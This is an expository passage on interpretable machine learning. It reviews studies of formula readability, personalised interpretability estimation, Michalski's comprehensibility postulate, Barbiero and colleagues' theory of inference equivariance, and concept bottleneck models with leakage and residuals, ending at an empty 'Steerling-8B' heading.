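All the experiments described so far used trees, rules, tables or linear models. Most of the evidence on formulas comes from one group of researchers. In the earlier study, *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data*, participants rated generic expressions with no subject matter, so the study tested only the form of the expressions. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people could work with the formulas.

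They generated 1,000 random formulas with up to four unnamed variables and put an online quiz about them on a website. Each participant answered eight questions. Four concerned the output of a formula. For example, people had to choose the value closest to

(5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14)

when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28. The top is 41 and the bottom is almost exactly −1, so the answer is −41. The other four questions concerned how a formula behaves as one variable changes, for instance whether its value is always defined.

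The researchers received 334 responses, or 2,672 answers, from academic departments, Twitter and a Reddit forum for people who enjoy mathematics. They grouped formulas with similar structures and scored each group by multiplying the proportion of correct answers by the participants' average confidence. They then fitted a linear model to these scores:

score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nesting

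Size is the node count. Non-arithmetic operations include sine and cosine, and nesting counts how often one is applied directly to another. Adding "+ x" to a formula lowers the score by 0.9 because it adds two nodes and one operation. Taking the sine of an existing cosine lowers it by 8.6, about as much as adding "+ x" nine or ten times.

The pendulum's straight line has a survey score of 77.1, which makes it easier to read than the shorter square-root formula, which scores 73.9 at most. This agrees with the earlier finding that nested expressions are hard to read. The measure in Aldeia's thesis that penalises nesting puts the two formulas in the same order.

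The score is only a rough guide. It explained only about half of the variation between groups of formulas, and the researchers fitted it to just 73 groups. It also treats predicting a value and describing a formula's behaviour as equally good signs of understanding, even though someone with a calculator could find the output of a long formula without knowing how it behaves.

More importantly, nobody knew what the variables stood for. The score therefore measures how hard a formula's structure is to follow, but not how directly the formula maps to human concepts.

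Virgolin and his colleagues used the score to guide a search for formulas on 13 datasets. They report that the resulting formulas were as accurate as those from a search for small formulas, or more accurate, at a comparable trade-off with interpretability. They also describe the results as "arguably more interpretable", but they did not test these formulas with readers.

### Learning one person's preferences

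A single score can't reflect differences between readers, so the same group next tried to learn what each person prefers. In *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021) used genetic programming to search for formulas. During the search, the user sees pairs of formulas and picks the more interpretable one in each pair. A neural network learns from these choices to estimate how interpretable the user would find other formulas. The search then favors formulas that score well on both this estimate and accuracy.

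The network represents each formula by six numbers, including its size, number of constants and number of different variables. Its initial estimates come from the survey score and help guide the search before the user has made many choices. To save the user effort, the program requests feedback on the formulas for which the network's predictions are least certain. A session takes about ten minutes.

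Sixty-one engineering students in Italy and Sweden tried the system on data about house prices in Boston, credit applications in Germany, or both. At the end, they compared some of their personalised formulas with formulas of similar accuracy that the program had found by using the survey score or minimising size. They did not know which was which.

The choice of method made little difference when the formulas were simple. With more complicated formulas for house prices, students preferred their personalised formulas to those based on the survey score by a margin of about 15%, and to those based on size by about 20%. For credit, they preferred the personalised formulas to those based on the survey score by about 10%, but preferred those based on size to the personalised ones by about 7%. The personalised formulas also tended to be slightly less accurate, perhaps because the estimate of interpretability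 changed during the search.

The researchers compared how the networks trained by different students ranked about 9,000 formulas. On a scale where 0 means identical rankings and 1 means agreement no better than random, two students' networks differed by 0.13 on average. The networks differed from the survey score by an average of 0.2, and from a ranking by size by an average of 0.25. So the networks mostly agreed, although some pairs differed a lot. Some of this agreement may be because every network started from the same survey score and used the same six numbers.

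The students compared formulas in variables such as x₅ and x₁₂ without knowing that these described houses or borrowers, so they could judge only the form. Some formulas contained needless terms such as x₁₂/x₁₂, which equals 1, because the program did not simplify them. The researchers say the study's main limitation is that it involved no experts in housing or credit and described formulas to the network by rather general features. They expect a stronger preference for personalised formulas once experts take part and the network can use more specialised features, such as which variables appear in a formula.

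A later experiment did not show that personalisation reliably helps. Nadizar and colleagues gave a more general version of the system to 42 students of computer science and engineering in Trieste, using the Boston data and a dataset about heating. In a blind comparison, the students tended to prefer the formulas the program had found without their help.

Nadizar and colleagues think the network had too little data to learn from. Students made about 50 choices per session, compared with about 100 in the earlier study, and the new version described formulas in a more general way that required more examples. The network often failed to predict which formula a student would choose. Students who had made many choices tended to prefer the personalised formulas, but they may have been more interested in the task from the start.

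Both experiments measured which formulas people call interpretable, but neither tested whether people could predict the output of the formula they chose, spot an error in it or make a better decision with it. A preference for a formula is not strong evidence that people can do any of these things, because longer rules can seem more plausible and visible weights can make mistakes harder to notice.

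No published experiment, even from 2025 or 2026, seems to have compared how well people understand a formula and a decision tree for the same function. The obesity rule would be a good first test case. Some readers could use the formula and others the 54-leaf tree, with the variables labelled "weight" and "height" for half of each group and x₁ and x₂ for the other half.

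## The argument that outputs must be both compact and tied to concepts

In the experiments, readers had trouble with long models and with unfamiliar terms. Decades earlier, Ryszard Michalski, an early machine learning researcher, had called for models that avoid both problems. His *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning* (1983) set out what he called the comprehensibility postulate, under which a program that learns from examples should describe them much as a human expert would. Each component of the description should be a single "chunk" of information that people can read directly in natural language.

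In psychology, a chunk is anything a person can hold in mind as one item. The digits 1, 9, 4 and 5 are four items to a child learning to count, but one to an adult who recognises the year. The postulate therefore calls for names, because every chunk needs one, and for brevity, because experts rarely give very long descriptions.

Early machine learning research shared this aim. Duch, Setiono and Żurada (2004) recall in *Computational Intelligence Methods for Rule-Based Data Understanding* that machine learning began as a search for rules that an expert might have written and that could be stated in natural language. This wasn't always feasible, so the field later broadened to include every method that learns from data.

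Brevity was easier to build into a program than meaningful names, because a program can count symbols, but the count doesn't show whether anyone knows what they mean. Fürnkranz and colleagues note that Michalski also saw the need for a criterion to choose among the unlimited number of hypotheses that fit any data, and that the usual criterion is simplicity. The philosopher H. R. Post warned in 1960 against judging a theory's simplicity by its linguistic form alone. Pedro Domingos concluded in 1999 that machine learning should interpret Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple hypotheses, as a preference for comprehensible models.

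### The premises and the four cases

The case for requiring both properties has three premises:

1. Readers have limited capacity, so they can only take in a limited number of parts in the time they have.
2. A symbol tells a reader something about the world only if she knows what it stands for.
3. A compact model need not use symbols she knows, and a model that uses them need not be compact.

The first two premises alone imply that a model needs both properties. The third is that a program designed to achieve only one of them can't be relied on to produce the other.

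A single rule can illustrate all four combinations. Michalski (1991), in *Searching for Knowledge in a World Flooded with Facts*, describes a program that learned to classify cartoon robots. According to its rules, a robot belongs to Class 1 if it has a red, green or blue jacket and a round or octagonal head, or if it has a yellow jacket and a square head. Suppose these are the only jackets and heads, and that every robot also holds one of three objects and either smiles or doesn't. There are then 72 possible robots, 42 of which belong to Class 1. These are four ways to write the same function:

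| Form | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Short and named | the two rules about jackets and heads |
| Short and unnamed | "a is 1, 2 or 3 and b is 1 or 2, or a is 4 and b is 3" |
| Long and named | 42 descriptions, such as "red jacket, round head, holding a flag, smiling" |
| Long and unnamed | 42 rows of codes, such as "1, 1, 2, 1" |

With the first form, the reader can classify a robot by looking at it, and can see that smiles and flags make no difference. The second form shows her that only two inputs matter, but not which two. The third lets her classify any robot by looking it up, but she would have to compare many entries to notice that the smile is irrelevant. The fourth gives her neither advantage, and the millions of unlabelled weights in a neural network are even harder to use.

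The table also supports the third premise. Replacing the names with codes doesn't change the rule's length, and listing every robot keeps the names intact.

As with large trees, whether the first premise holds depends on the task. The list of 42 robots works well for someone who only wants to classify one robot, so the argument is much stronger for a reader who wants to understand the whole model.

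### When names change the length

The third premise is true of length on the page, but less clearly of length as the reader experiences it. Some diagnoses require at least five of nine listed symptoms. This rule becomes a list of 126 combinations of five symptoms when written with only "and" and "or". In English it is one short phrase, because people already understand "at least five". Duch and colleagues point out that rules requiring some number of listed conditions are easy to define but can cover regions of complicated shape.

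A familiar name, such as "body-mass index" for a doctor, can reduce the number of chunks a reader needs to understand a model. If compactness means the number of chunks, it depends partly on the reader's vocabulary. Programs usually count nodes or leaves instead, which are the same for every reader. A program that minimises them may therefore still produce a model that takes a particular reader many chunks to understand.

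A model can also be compact and built from familiar concepts and still be hard to understand. For example, a rule might start with a positive whole number, halve it if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add one. It repeats this until it reaches 1, and answers "yes" if that took more than 100 steps. A schoolchild knows every word of this rule, but would need to work through 100 steps to find the answer for 27. Hardly anyone could say in general which numbers give "yes".

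Donald Michie had this kind of problem in mind when he wrote about a "human window". *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes the window as containing programs that balance storage and computation in a way a person can understand. The list of 42 robots needs a lot of storage and almost no computation, while the rule about halving and tripling needs almost no storage and a lot of computation. Most short trees and formulas need little of either. But the example shows that compactness and familiar concepts are not enough for understanding, and the argument from the three premises is only that they are necessary.

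### Translate, then infer, or infer, then translate

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) states the argument mathematically. It describes two routes from an input to an answer in the reader's own words.

Suppose the three inputs to the bank's loan model are labelled x₁₇, x₂₀₃ and x₈₈, and an applicant has the values 1, 0 and 1. On the first route, the model computes the output 1, and the reader translates this as "approved". On the second, she translates the inputs as "steady income, no home, has a guarantor" and then works out for herself that the bank will approve the loan. If the two routes lead to the same answer for every possible applicant, the model is interpretable to her.

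In symbols, let m be the model, h the reader's own way of reaching an answer, and τ the translation into her terms. Then m is interpretable to her if

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

Barbiero and colleagues call this property inference equivariance. It depends on the reader, because another person may have a different h. It can also hold partially, since the two routes may agree on only some inputs. In principle, any function can have the property, given a suitable translation and a reader who has learned to predict the function's outputs.

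The definition compares only answers, so it ignores how the model is written. It must give the same verdict on x(x + 1) and x² + x, and on a readable tree and a secret neural network that compute the same function. If a reader can predict the network's answers perfectly by her own method, the network is interpretable to her under this definition, even if she knows nothing about how it works. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) accept this point in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*. They still require that the reader be able to predict the model's output, but now also require the model to belong to a class that she can reason about. For example, a reader who can only reason in linear terms needs a linear model.

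### What makes a translation sound

Some translations change the meaning. If the reader translates x₁₇ as "owns a car", for example, the two routes will soon give different answers. Barbiero and colleagues therefore need to define when a translation preserves meaning, and they start from a definition of a concept.

They define a concept as a set of descriptions paired with a set of objects. The objects must be exactly those that fit all the descriptions, and the descriptions must be exactly those that are true of all the objects. Adding a description usually narrows the concept. For example, fewer things are both red and round than are red.

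A translation is sound if the new words apply to the same things as the old ones. Translating "red" as the Latin "rubrum" is sound, for example, because both words apply to red things. Similarly, "steady income" is a sound translation of x₁₇ if x₁₇ equals 1 for exactly those applicants who, in the reader's judgement, have a steady income. If x₁₇ also equals 1 for students with a single large grant, the reader will misunderstand some of the bank's decisions.

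The two routes can agree even when the model's labels are wrong. Barbiero and colleagues imagine a model that looks at images of the digits 0 and 1 and predicts whether the number is even. It has two internal variables labelled with the Latin words for "none" and "one", but the variable labelled "one" is active when the image shows a zero. A translation that swaps the labels back makes both routes agree on every image. But a reader who trusts the labels will mistake each variable for the other, even though the model's final answers are all correct. Nobody can tell from the data alone which translation is intended, so someone has to compare the variables with human-labelled cases.

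### How many cases a reader would have to check

The reader could confirm that the two routes always agree by checking every possible combination of inputs. The bank's model has only eight combinations, but a model with D yes/no inputs has 2ᴰ, which soon becomes too many to check as D grows. Barbiero and colleagues therefore look for conditions under which the task is manageable.

The theorem gives two main conditions. The output must depend on the inputs only through a smaller number, K, of variables that keep all the relevant information. Each of these variables, and the output, must also have a sound translation into the reader's terms. According to the theorem, the reader can check the model in a number of steps that grows slower than exponentially in D if and only if both conditions hold. The first condition resembles compactness and the second resembles direct mapping, so the theorem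 appears to prove that a readable model needs both.

One half of the proof is simple. If only K yes/no concepts matter, there are at most 2ᴷ combinations to check, and each check covers every input with that combination. For example, two photographs of red apples may differ in thousands of pixels, but one check covers both if the model labels them both "red, round".

But "fewer" steps can still be far too many for a person to check. Ten yes/no concepts have 1,024 combinations, which a reader could check in a few days. Fifty have about 10¹⁵, which would take about 36 million years at one per second. The theorem also applies when K is just one less than D, which only halves the number of combinations. Its first condition is therefore much weaker than compactness in the ordinary sense.

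The other half of the proof, which claims that the conditions are necessary, treats the model as a bare table of inputs and outputs, but a reader often knows more than that. Suppose a model adds up 50 weighted yes/no inputs and outputs the total, and the reader's own rule has the same form. She can check the total when every input is 0 and when each input alone is 1. If her rule gives the same 51 totals, it agrees with the model on all 10¹⁵ combinations, even though she has not reduced the number of variables.

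Barbiero and colleagues themselves recommend building a model from simple steps with few inputs each, which makes it easier to check. For example, the formula for the lamp with 50 switches uses the exclusive-or operator 49 times, and each use has only four combinations of inputs. Checking every use separately takes 196 checks, but a reader who notices that the operator is always the same needs only four. She also needs to understand the intermediate results. In this formula, each one represents whether an odd number of the switches so far are up, which is easy to describe. The intermediate results in a formula from symbolic regression often have no such description.

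These examples suggest that the structure of a model matters more than the number of its variables. A model is manageable if its reader can divide it into a modest number of parts, check each one, and see how they fit together. This criterion is closer to Michalski's idea of chunks than to the condition in the theorem.

The condition about translation has the least support in the proof. Barbiero and colleagues argue in one sentence that, without sound translations, the reader can't interpret the variables individually. This is plausible, but it amounts to the second premise of the informal argument. The theorem therefore helps clarify what the argument claims, but it isn't independent evidence that a readable model must use the reader's concepts.

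### Three premises for a limited reader

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) presents a later theory from an overlapping group of researchers. It explicitly assumes a reader with a fixed vocabulary, a way of deciding how well each word applies to an object, and limited time or computing power. It then proposes three premises about what makes a model interpretable to such a reader.

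The first is concept alignment, which requires every shared word, operator and relation to mean the same thing in the model as it does to the reader. Barbiero and colleagues test this by looking at what happens when an object changes. If the reader thinks that enlarging an apple increases its size, the model's score for "size" should rise too. How much it rises doesn't matter, because people also measure size in different units. This test seems reasonable for comparisons, but less so for models with cut-offs. A model could rank patients' blood pressure in the same order as a doctor does but use a different cut-off for "high".

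Logical operators such as "and" also need a shared meaning. In Barbiero and colleagues' example, a reader thinks an object is round to a degree of 0.9 and small to a degree of 0.3. She multiplies these scores, so the object is "small and round" to a degree of 0.27. Another reader might use the lower score, 0.3. "And" can therefore be misunderstood, as it probably was by some people who judged rules about mushrooms.

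The second premise is that the concepts must fully determine the output. If a model is supposed to recognise an apple by its small size and round shape, changing the background of the photograph should not change the prediction. Michalski's postulate has no clear equivalent of this premise. An ordinary tree or formula whose inputs are the concepts satisfies the premise automatically, because it has no other source of information. A neural network can easily violate it by using information that its named concepts do not carry.

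The third premise is that the model must combine concepts in ways the reader can work with in the time she has. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a rule with a thousand conditions, which nobody can make sense of as a whole even if every condition has a clear meaning. This is a larger version of the long and named case.

Together, the first and third premises are very close to the conclusion of the informal argument, so a theory that starts from them can't prove it. Barbiero and colleagues compare the premises with Euclid's postulates, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry. They do not claim that the premises are true of every reader. The theory offers a way to derive measurements and model designs from stated assumptions about a reader. Tests on language models, for example, can examine whether those designs work, but finding out whether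 the assumptions describe real people requires experiments with readers.

### Tools that extend the reader's capacity

Readers can use tools to work through a model. If a calculator can apply a long formula and software can search a large tree for the reason behind a refusal, the model itself may not need to be short.

That is right for many individual questions, if the software finds an exact answer. But the answer still has to be short and use words the reader knows, so the two requirements apply to the tool's output instead of to the model.

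Understanding the whole model is harder. A tool might give a short summary of a very long tree, but Rudin's argument about explanations applies here too. If the summary is exact, it could replace the tree, and if it isn't, it is wrong about some cases. A tool can find a short representation of a function only if one exists.

Pictures can also extend a reader's capacity. Michalski describes a program that draws every possible robot as a cell in a diagram, where rules appear as regular blocks. The reader can place a learned rule beside the correct one and see exactly where they differ. This works well for 72 robots, but adding ten yes/no properties would produce 73,728 cells. Michalski recommends the method only when the number of possibilities is not too large.

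People also have to think of a check before they can use a tool to run it. Software could check what a very long formula predicts for distant planets, but a reader is more likely to think of doing so if the formula is short enough to look over and she recognises its parts. For a reader with good tools, the first premise is therefore weaker but still true.

### Notation and other ways of understanding

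Many readers find a formula easier to follow than a paragraph, so Michalski's mention of natural language need not exclude mathematics. A biologist reads dN/dt = 0.5N as "the population grows in proportion to its size" without translating it symbol by symbol. She has learned the notation much as she might learn a foreign language, and she now reads some expressions as single chunks. The Standard Interpretable Model allows for this because its vocabulary can include operators and functions as well as words.

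So the second premise should require a language that the intended reader knows, even if it isn't everyday language. The specification must then include that reader's training. For example, an equation can be the best form for an engineer but useless to the people who live near her bridge.

Anyone who has learned algebra knows how to square F, but she can't tell from the algebra alone whether squaring F makes sense. Rowan and Doostan illustrate this by comparing a beam with a student's test scores. The reader therefore needs to understand the quantities in a formula as well as its notation. Duch and colleagues make a similar point about rules that combine several inputs into a new quantity, which they compare to mixing apples with oranges.

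They also question the premise itself, because people understand a good deal that they can't put into words. Someone can recognise a friend's handwriting instantly without being able to say what is distinctive about it. Psychology experiments suggest that people sort things into natural categories by comparing them with remembered examples and typical cases rather than by applying logical rules. The boundaries of these categories may be too complicated to describe in language.

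A model's concepts don't all need definitions, but people do need to apply them consistently. If experienced radiologists agree on which scans contain a "suspicious shadow", a model can use that phrase even though none of them could define it exactly. If they disagree, the phrase will mean something different to each of them. The premise that outputs must be tied to concepts is therefore about shared use, which people can test by comparing their judgements on new cases.

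### Concepts that nobody has yet

If every part of a model must match a concept its reader already has, it seems the model could never teach her anything really new. This may be the argument's most serious difficulty, particularly in science.

Kepler's third law of planetary motion, which he published in 1619, is a useful test. The law is T = a^1.5, where T is the time a planet takes to orbit the Sun, in Earth years, and a is its distance from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's distance. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so the law gives it a year of 11.9 Earth years, which is correct.

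Kepler's readers understood distances and times, and they could do the calculation. The law was already interpretable to them in Barbiero and colleagues' sense, because translating and then inferring gave the same answer as inferring and then translating. But nobody could explain why the power was 1.5. They had no concept for a distance raised to that power, and they knew of no process that would produce one.

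Newton supplied the explanation in 1687. For a circular orbit, it takes only a few steps. A planet that covers the distance 2πa in time T has a speed of 2πa/T. Anything that moves in a circle accelerates towards the centre at a rate equal to its speed squared divided by the radius, which here is 4π²a/T². Gravity produces an acceleration of GM/a², where M is the mass of the Sun and G is a constant. Setting these two equal gives

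T² = (4π²/GM) · a³,

and taking the square root gives Kepler's power of 1.5. The constant in front also acquires a meaning, because it depends on the mass at the centre. The moons of Jupiter follow the same law with a different constant, since they go round Jupiter and not the Sun.

Newton's work gave readers new concepts to connect to Kepler's law, but didn't change the law's length or predictions. If scientists had rejected every formula without a known explanation, they would have rejected Kepler's law in 1619, and Newton would have lacked one of the facts he needed. Scientists therefore have a strong reason to keep short formulas whose form they can't yet explain, as Rowan and Doostan also suggest.

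Kepler's law is a weaker objection to the demand for named parts, because it contains only two variables and people had words for both. It would probably have passed Michalski's test, since an astronomer could read it aloud and apply it. Newton's theory is a harder case. Most of his readers did not have the idea that the Sun attracts a planet across empty space, and some of the best of them, including Huygens and Leibniz, found it unacceptable. People had to learn the concept before they could understand Newton's law.

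Michalski did not want to limit programs to the concepts in the data either. He describes a program, AQ17, that can create new attributes by combining the original ones or by asking an expert for advice. Such a program might discover body-mass index from height and weight. Under the postulate, people must then be able to read the new attribute as a single chunk.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim address this problem for modern AI systems in their 2025 position paper *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They propose coining new words for concepts that humans and machines do not yet share. A new word would give readers a single chunk for a concept that previously had only a long description or no description at all.

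Coining the word is easier than teaching readers when to use it. Barbiero and colleagues' account of concepts suggests a way to test whether a reader has learned this. The teacher can show her some cases to which the model applies the word, then ask her whether it applies to cases she hasn't seen. If her answers match the model's on nearly all of them, she has probably acquired the concept, even if she can't define it. If they often differ, the word is still an unexplained label to her.

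In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts of this kind from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself rather than from human games, and tried to teach them to chess grandmasters. This matters for the argument because it treats the reader's vocabulary as something that can expand to include the machine's concepts. But grandmasters are exceptionally well prepared to learn them, since they already have a rich vocabulary for chess positions and are used to studying examples for hours. Success with grandmasters would not show that a beginner could learn the same concepts, or that people could learn concepts from a field where they can't easily check whether a decision was good.

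The second premise therefore needs to change, because requiring existing concepts is too strict. A symbol informs a reader if she knows what it stands for or can learn it in the time she has. This allows for discovery, but learning takes effort, and in the experiment with fictional aliens, new terms slowed people down more than extra length did. Five new concepts might be worth learning for a scientist who will use a model for years, but five hundred would make the model as unreadable as one that is too long. A defendant has only a short time to contest a prediction, so she needs to know nearly every concept in the model already.

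## Neural networks and larger systems built on named concepts

A decision tree that tests pixels is hard to follow because readers have no concept for the brightness of a single pixel. A concept bottleneck model avoids this problem by using a neural network in two parts. The first part predicts a list of named concepts from the raw input, and the second computes the answer from those concepts alone. The second part can be an ordinary tree, linear rule or formula, even when the input is a photograph.

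### How a concept bottleneck works

Suppose a clinic wants a program that decides from a photograph of a mole whether to refer the patient to a specialist. For each of several thousand photographs, doctors record whether the mole is asymmetric, whether its border is uneven, its width in millimetres, and whether the patient should be referred.

The first part of the model computes concept scores c = φ(x) from the photograph x, and the second computes the output y = ψ(c). As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains, training has two objectives. One penalises differences between the concept scores and the doctors' labels, and the other penalises wrong final decisions. In the original version, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, ψ is a weighted sum, for example

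referral score = 2 × asymmetry + 1 × uneven border + 0.3 × width,

with a referral if the score is at least 4. If the network gives a mole 0.8 for asymmetry, 0.5 for an uneven border and a width of 7 mm, the score is 1.6 + 0.5 + 2.1 = 4.2, so the patient gets a referral. A doctor who thinks the mole looks fairly symmetrical can change the 0.8 to 0.2. The score then falls to 3.0, and the program no longer recommends a referral. An ordinary neural network has no such number for her to correct.

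The first part is still a black box, so nobody can tell from its weights why this mole scored 0.8 for asymmetry. This is a minor problem if a doctor can check the asymmetry by eye, but a more serious one if only the network can detect the concept.

### Leakage

The main fault of these models is leakage, where a concept score carries information that its name does not describe. Suppose doctors often lay a ruler beside moles that worry them, so a ruler in the photograph predicts referral well. "Ruler" is not one of the concepts, but if both parts of the model train together, the network may learn to give asymmetric moles a score of 0.75 without a ruler and 0.85 with one. Either score counts as "asymmetric", so this barely hurts performance on the first objective, and it improves the final decisions. If the second part is a decision tree, it may then split on whether asymmetry is above 0.8,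 a test that appears to be about shape but mostly detects rulers.

Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. A doctor who is certain that a mole is asymmetric might raise its asymmetry score to 1, and the tree would then respond as if the picture contained a ruler.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a variable labeled "sports" that also contains hidden information about gender. Changing the variable still changes the output by exactly the amount the explanation predicts, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal that the label is incomplete.

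One remedy is to train the two parts separately. The first part is trained only to match the doctors' labels, so training doesn't reward it for encoding the ruler. The second part is trained on those same labels, which are either 0 or 1 for asymmetry, so it can't learn to use a difference between 0.75 and 0.85. Separate training may reduce accuracy, because the model loses any useful information it was getting from the leak. That loss is desirable if the information was about rulers, but not if it was about a real symptom missing from the list.

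### When a machine supplies the labels

Having doctors label concepts is expensive, so researchers often take the labels from a model trained on images and text. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero and colleagues tested three such models (CLIP, Moondream2 and Qwen2) on the concept "red". They made a series of increasingly red copies of a handwritten digit and had each model compare every pair. The models disagreed in most cases and deviated significantly from the correct order. Moondream2 and Qwen2 sometimes changed their answer when the two images swapped places.

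The researchers then corrected Moondream2's errors without retraining it. They made a set of reference images ordered by redness, matched each test image to the reference with the most similar internal representation, and ranked the test images by their matches. This ranking was perfect, so Moondream2 had apparently represented redness well enough but made errors when turning that representation into an answer. This was a small test of one colour, but "red" is about as simple as a visual concept can be, and I expect a concept like "uneven border" to be at least as hard.

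A low average error in the concept scores doesn't guarantee that they represent the intended concepts either. In a simulation by Barbiero and colleagues, the network whose scores were closest to the human scores also most often ranked pairs of cases in the opposite order from humans.

### Trees, linear rules and formulas as the final step

Once the concepts have names, the second part of the mole model could take any of these forms:

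- a decision tree: "Wider than 6 mm? If yes, refer if it is asymmetric; if no, do not refer."
- a linear rule: the weighted sum above
- a formula: refer if asymmetry × width² is at least 30

Designers usually choose one form of rule in advance and apply a single rule to every case. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) varies both the form and the number of rules. Its model has a fixed set of rules, and another neural network, the selector, picks which rule to apply to each input. In the linear version, every rule is a weighted sum of the concepts.

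In the symbolic version, the user lists the operators she understands, and PySR searches for formulas that use them. Training first uses small neural networks as placeholders for the rules, while the selector learns to sort cases into groups. PySR then finds a formula for each group, and these formulas replace the placeholders. A user who dislikes exponentials can rerun the search without them and keep the rest of the model. De Santis and colleagues allowed only +, − and × for classification, and thirteen operators for predicting numbers. They report that the approach can match the accuracy of black-box models on their benchmarks, and that it does up to 65% better than rules made only of "and", "or" and "not" when there are many concepts.

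Enough linear rules can provably approximate any continuous function of the concepts, with a known upper limit on the error. For a smooth function of n concepts, this limit shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/n), where M is the number of rules. Halving the limit therefore takes twice as many rules with two concepts and 32 times as many with ten. Each rule can stay simple and use familiar names, but the reader may have to study a very large number of them.

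The selector is a weak point because it takes the whole photograph as input. Suppose the model has two rules, one that always recommends referral and one that never does. Both are readable, but the output depends entirely on which one the selector picks, and that choice could be based on the ruler. De Santis and colleagues are right that each rule uses only the concepts, but the choice of rule can depend on anything in the image. A small set of rules limits how much other information can affect the output, since a choice among four rules can convey at most two bits.

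### What a restriction to named concepts can cost

Barbiero and colleagues describe the cost of a bottleneck in terms of information. Let Z be everything the model could know about a case, C the named concepts computed from Z, Y the correct answer, and Ŷ the prediction of the best model of a permitted form, such as a linear rule. Write I(Y; Z) for the amount of information that Z carries about Y, in bits. Then

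I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z).

The concepts come from Z, so they can't contain more information about the answer than Z does. The prediction comes from the concepts, so it can't contain more information about the answer than they do, and it contains less if no rule of the permitted form can use all of that information.

Take the drug that helps men under 50 and women over 50, with equally many patients in all four groups. Now suppose that 10% of the patients in each group have a gene that reverses the effect. The best possible predictions are then:

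| What the model may use | Correct predictions | Information about the answer |
|---|---|---|
| the full record, including the gene | 100% | 1 bit |
| age group and sex, combined in any way | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| age group and sex, in one weighted sum with a cut-off | 70% | 0.17 bits |

Restricting the model to two named concepts loses nearly half the information, and restricting how it combines them loses most of the rest. Adding the gene to the list of concepts would remove the first loss, and using a small tree instead of a weighted sum would remove the second. The inequalities show that a restriction can never help a perfect predictor, but they don't determine how much it will hurt in a given case. They also don't cover a network trained on only a few hundred photographs, which might do better with concept labels because the labels identify relevant features.

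### Recovering the loss with a residual

If nobody can name the missing information, the designer can add a residual, a part of the model that uses information the named concepts do not carry. In the simplest version,

output = F(c) + r(z),

where F is the readable part and r is a neural network that sees everything. For the drug, r might learn to detect the gene.

Barbiero and colleagues propose two conditions to protect F. The first, isolation, requires that the residual not affect how F learns. Suppose a model learns to recognise apples from roundness and size, and its residual can also use texture. If texture makes the task easier and both parts train together, the residual will soon fit the answers by itself and F will stop learning. To prevent this, Barbiero and colleagues train F on its own errors and train the residual only to correct what F gets wrong, with no adjustments passing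 from the residual back to F. Switching off the residual then leaves the same model that training F alone would have produced.

The second condition, consistency, requires that changing a concept has the same effect with the residual as without it. If setting "round" to 0 lowers F's score for "apple" by 0.5, the whole model's score for "apple" must also fall by 0.5. The simple sum above satisfies this condition because r depends on the image and not on the concept scores.

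From this, Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". The mole example suggests otherwise. The readable part gave the mole 4.2, enough for a referral. Suppose a residual of −1.5 lowers the total to 2.7, which is too low for one. Both conditions can still hold. The residual had no influence on how the readable part learned, and changing asymmetry from 0.8 to 0.2 still lowers the total by 1.2. But the −1.5 decided the outcome, and nobody can say what it represents. Another patient with identical concept scores and a residual of zero would be referred.

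The output of a model with a residual therefore depends on more than named concepts. Barbiero and colleagues' theory requires the concepts to fully determine the output, and only the readable part meets this requirement. In their comparison of methods, they nevertheless count the isolated version as meeting it, presumably because the readable part remains intact inside the larger model.

A residual of this kind is still much better than an ordinary post hoc explanation, because the reader can see how large it is in each case. She can mostly ignore a residual of 0.01, but if the residual reverses the decision, she knows that the named concepts do not explain that decision. A second model that imitates a black box does not show her when its explanation fails.

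### Small language models with 623 concepts

Barbiero and colleagues tested these ideas on language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). They trained one opaque model and four concept-based ones on simple children's stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. They measured accuracy by perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means a model predicts about as well as someone choosing at random among ten equally likely tokens.

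| Model | Perplexity | Effect of changing a concept |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck, no residual | over 10 times that of the opaque model | the standard for comparison |
| Unconstrained residual | within a small factor of the opaque model | about a third of the standard |
| Design like Guide Labs' Steerling | within a small factor of the opaque model | the smallest of the four |
| Isolated residual | the lowest of the four | about two thirds of the standard |

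The model with the isolated residual was the most accurate of the concept-based models, and changing a concept had the same effect whether the residual was on or off. Turning up a group of related concepts more than doubled the probability of the corresponding words, as it did in the plain bottleneck. The low figure for the Steerling-like design is harder to interpret because the researchers had to change its concepts in a different way, at an earlier stage of the network.

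According to the paper's abstract, such models match opaque ones, but according to its results section, residuals only close most of the gap. The isolated version also had about 43% more parameters than the opaque model, which may account for some of its accuracy. More importantly, when the researchers switched off its residual, leaving it to depend only on named concepts, perplexity returned to roughly the level of the plain bottleneck. No setting let the model write fluently while depending only on named concepts.

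The plain bottleneck probably did so badly because its concepts were topics. Whether the next word is "the" or "she" depends mostly on grammar and the last few words, and topics give little information about either. A longer list that included grammatical concepts might do much better, but the reader would have more concepts to learn.

### Steerling-8B

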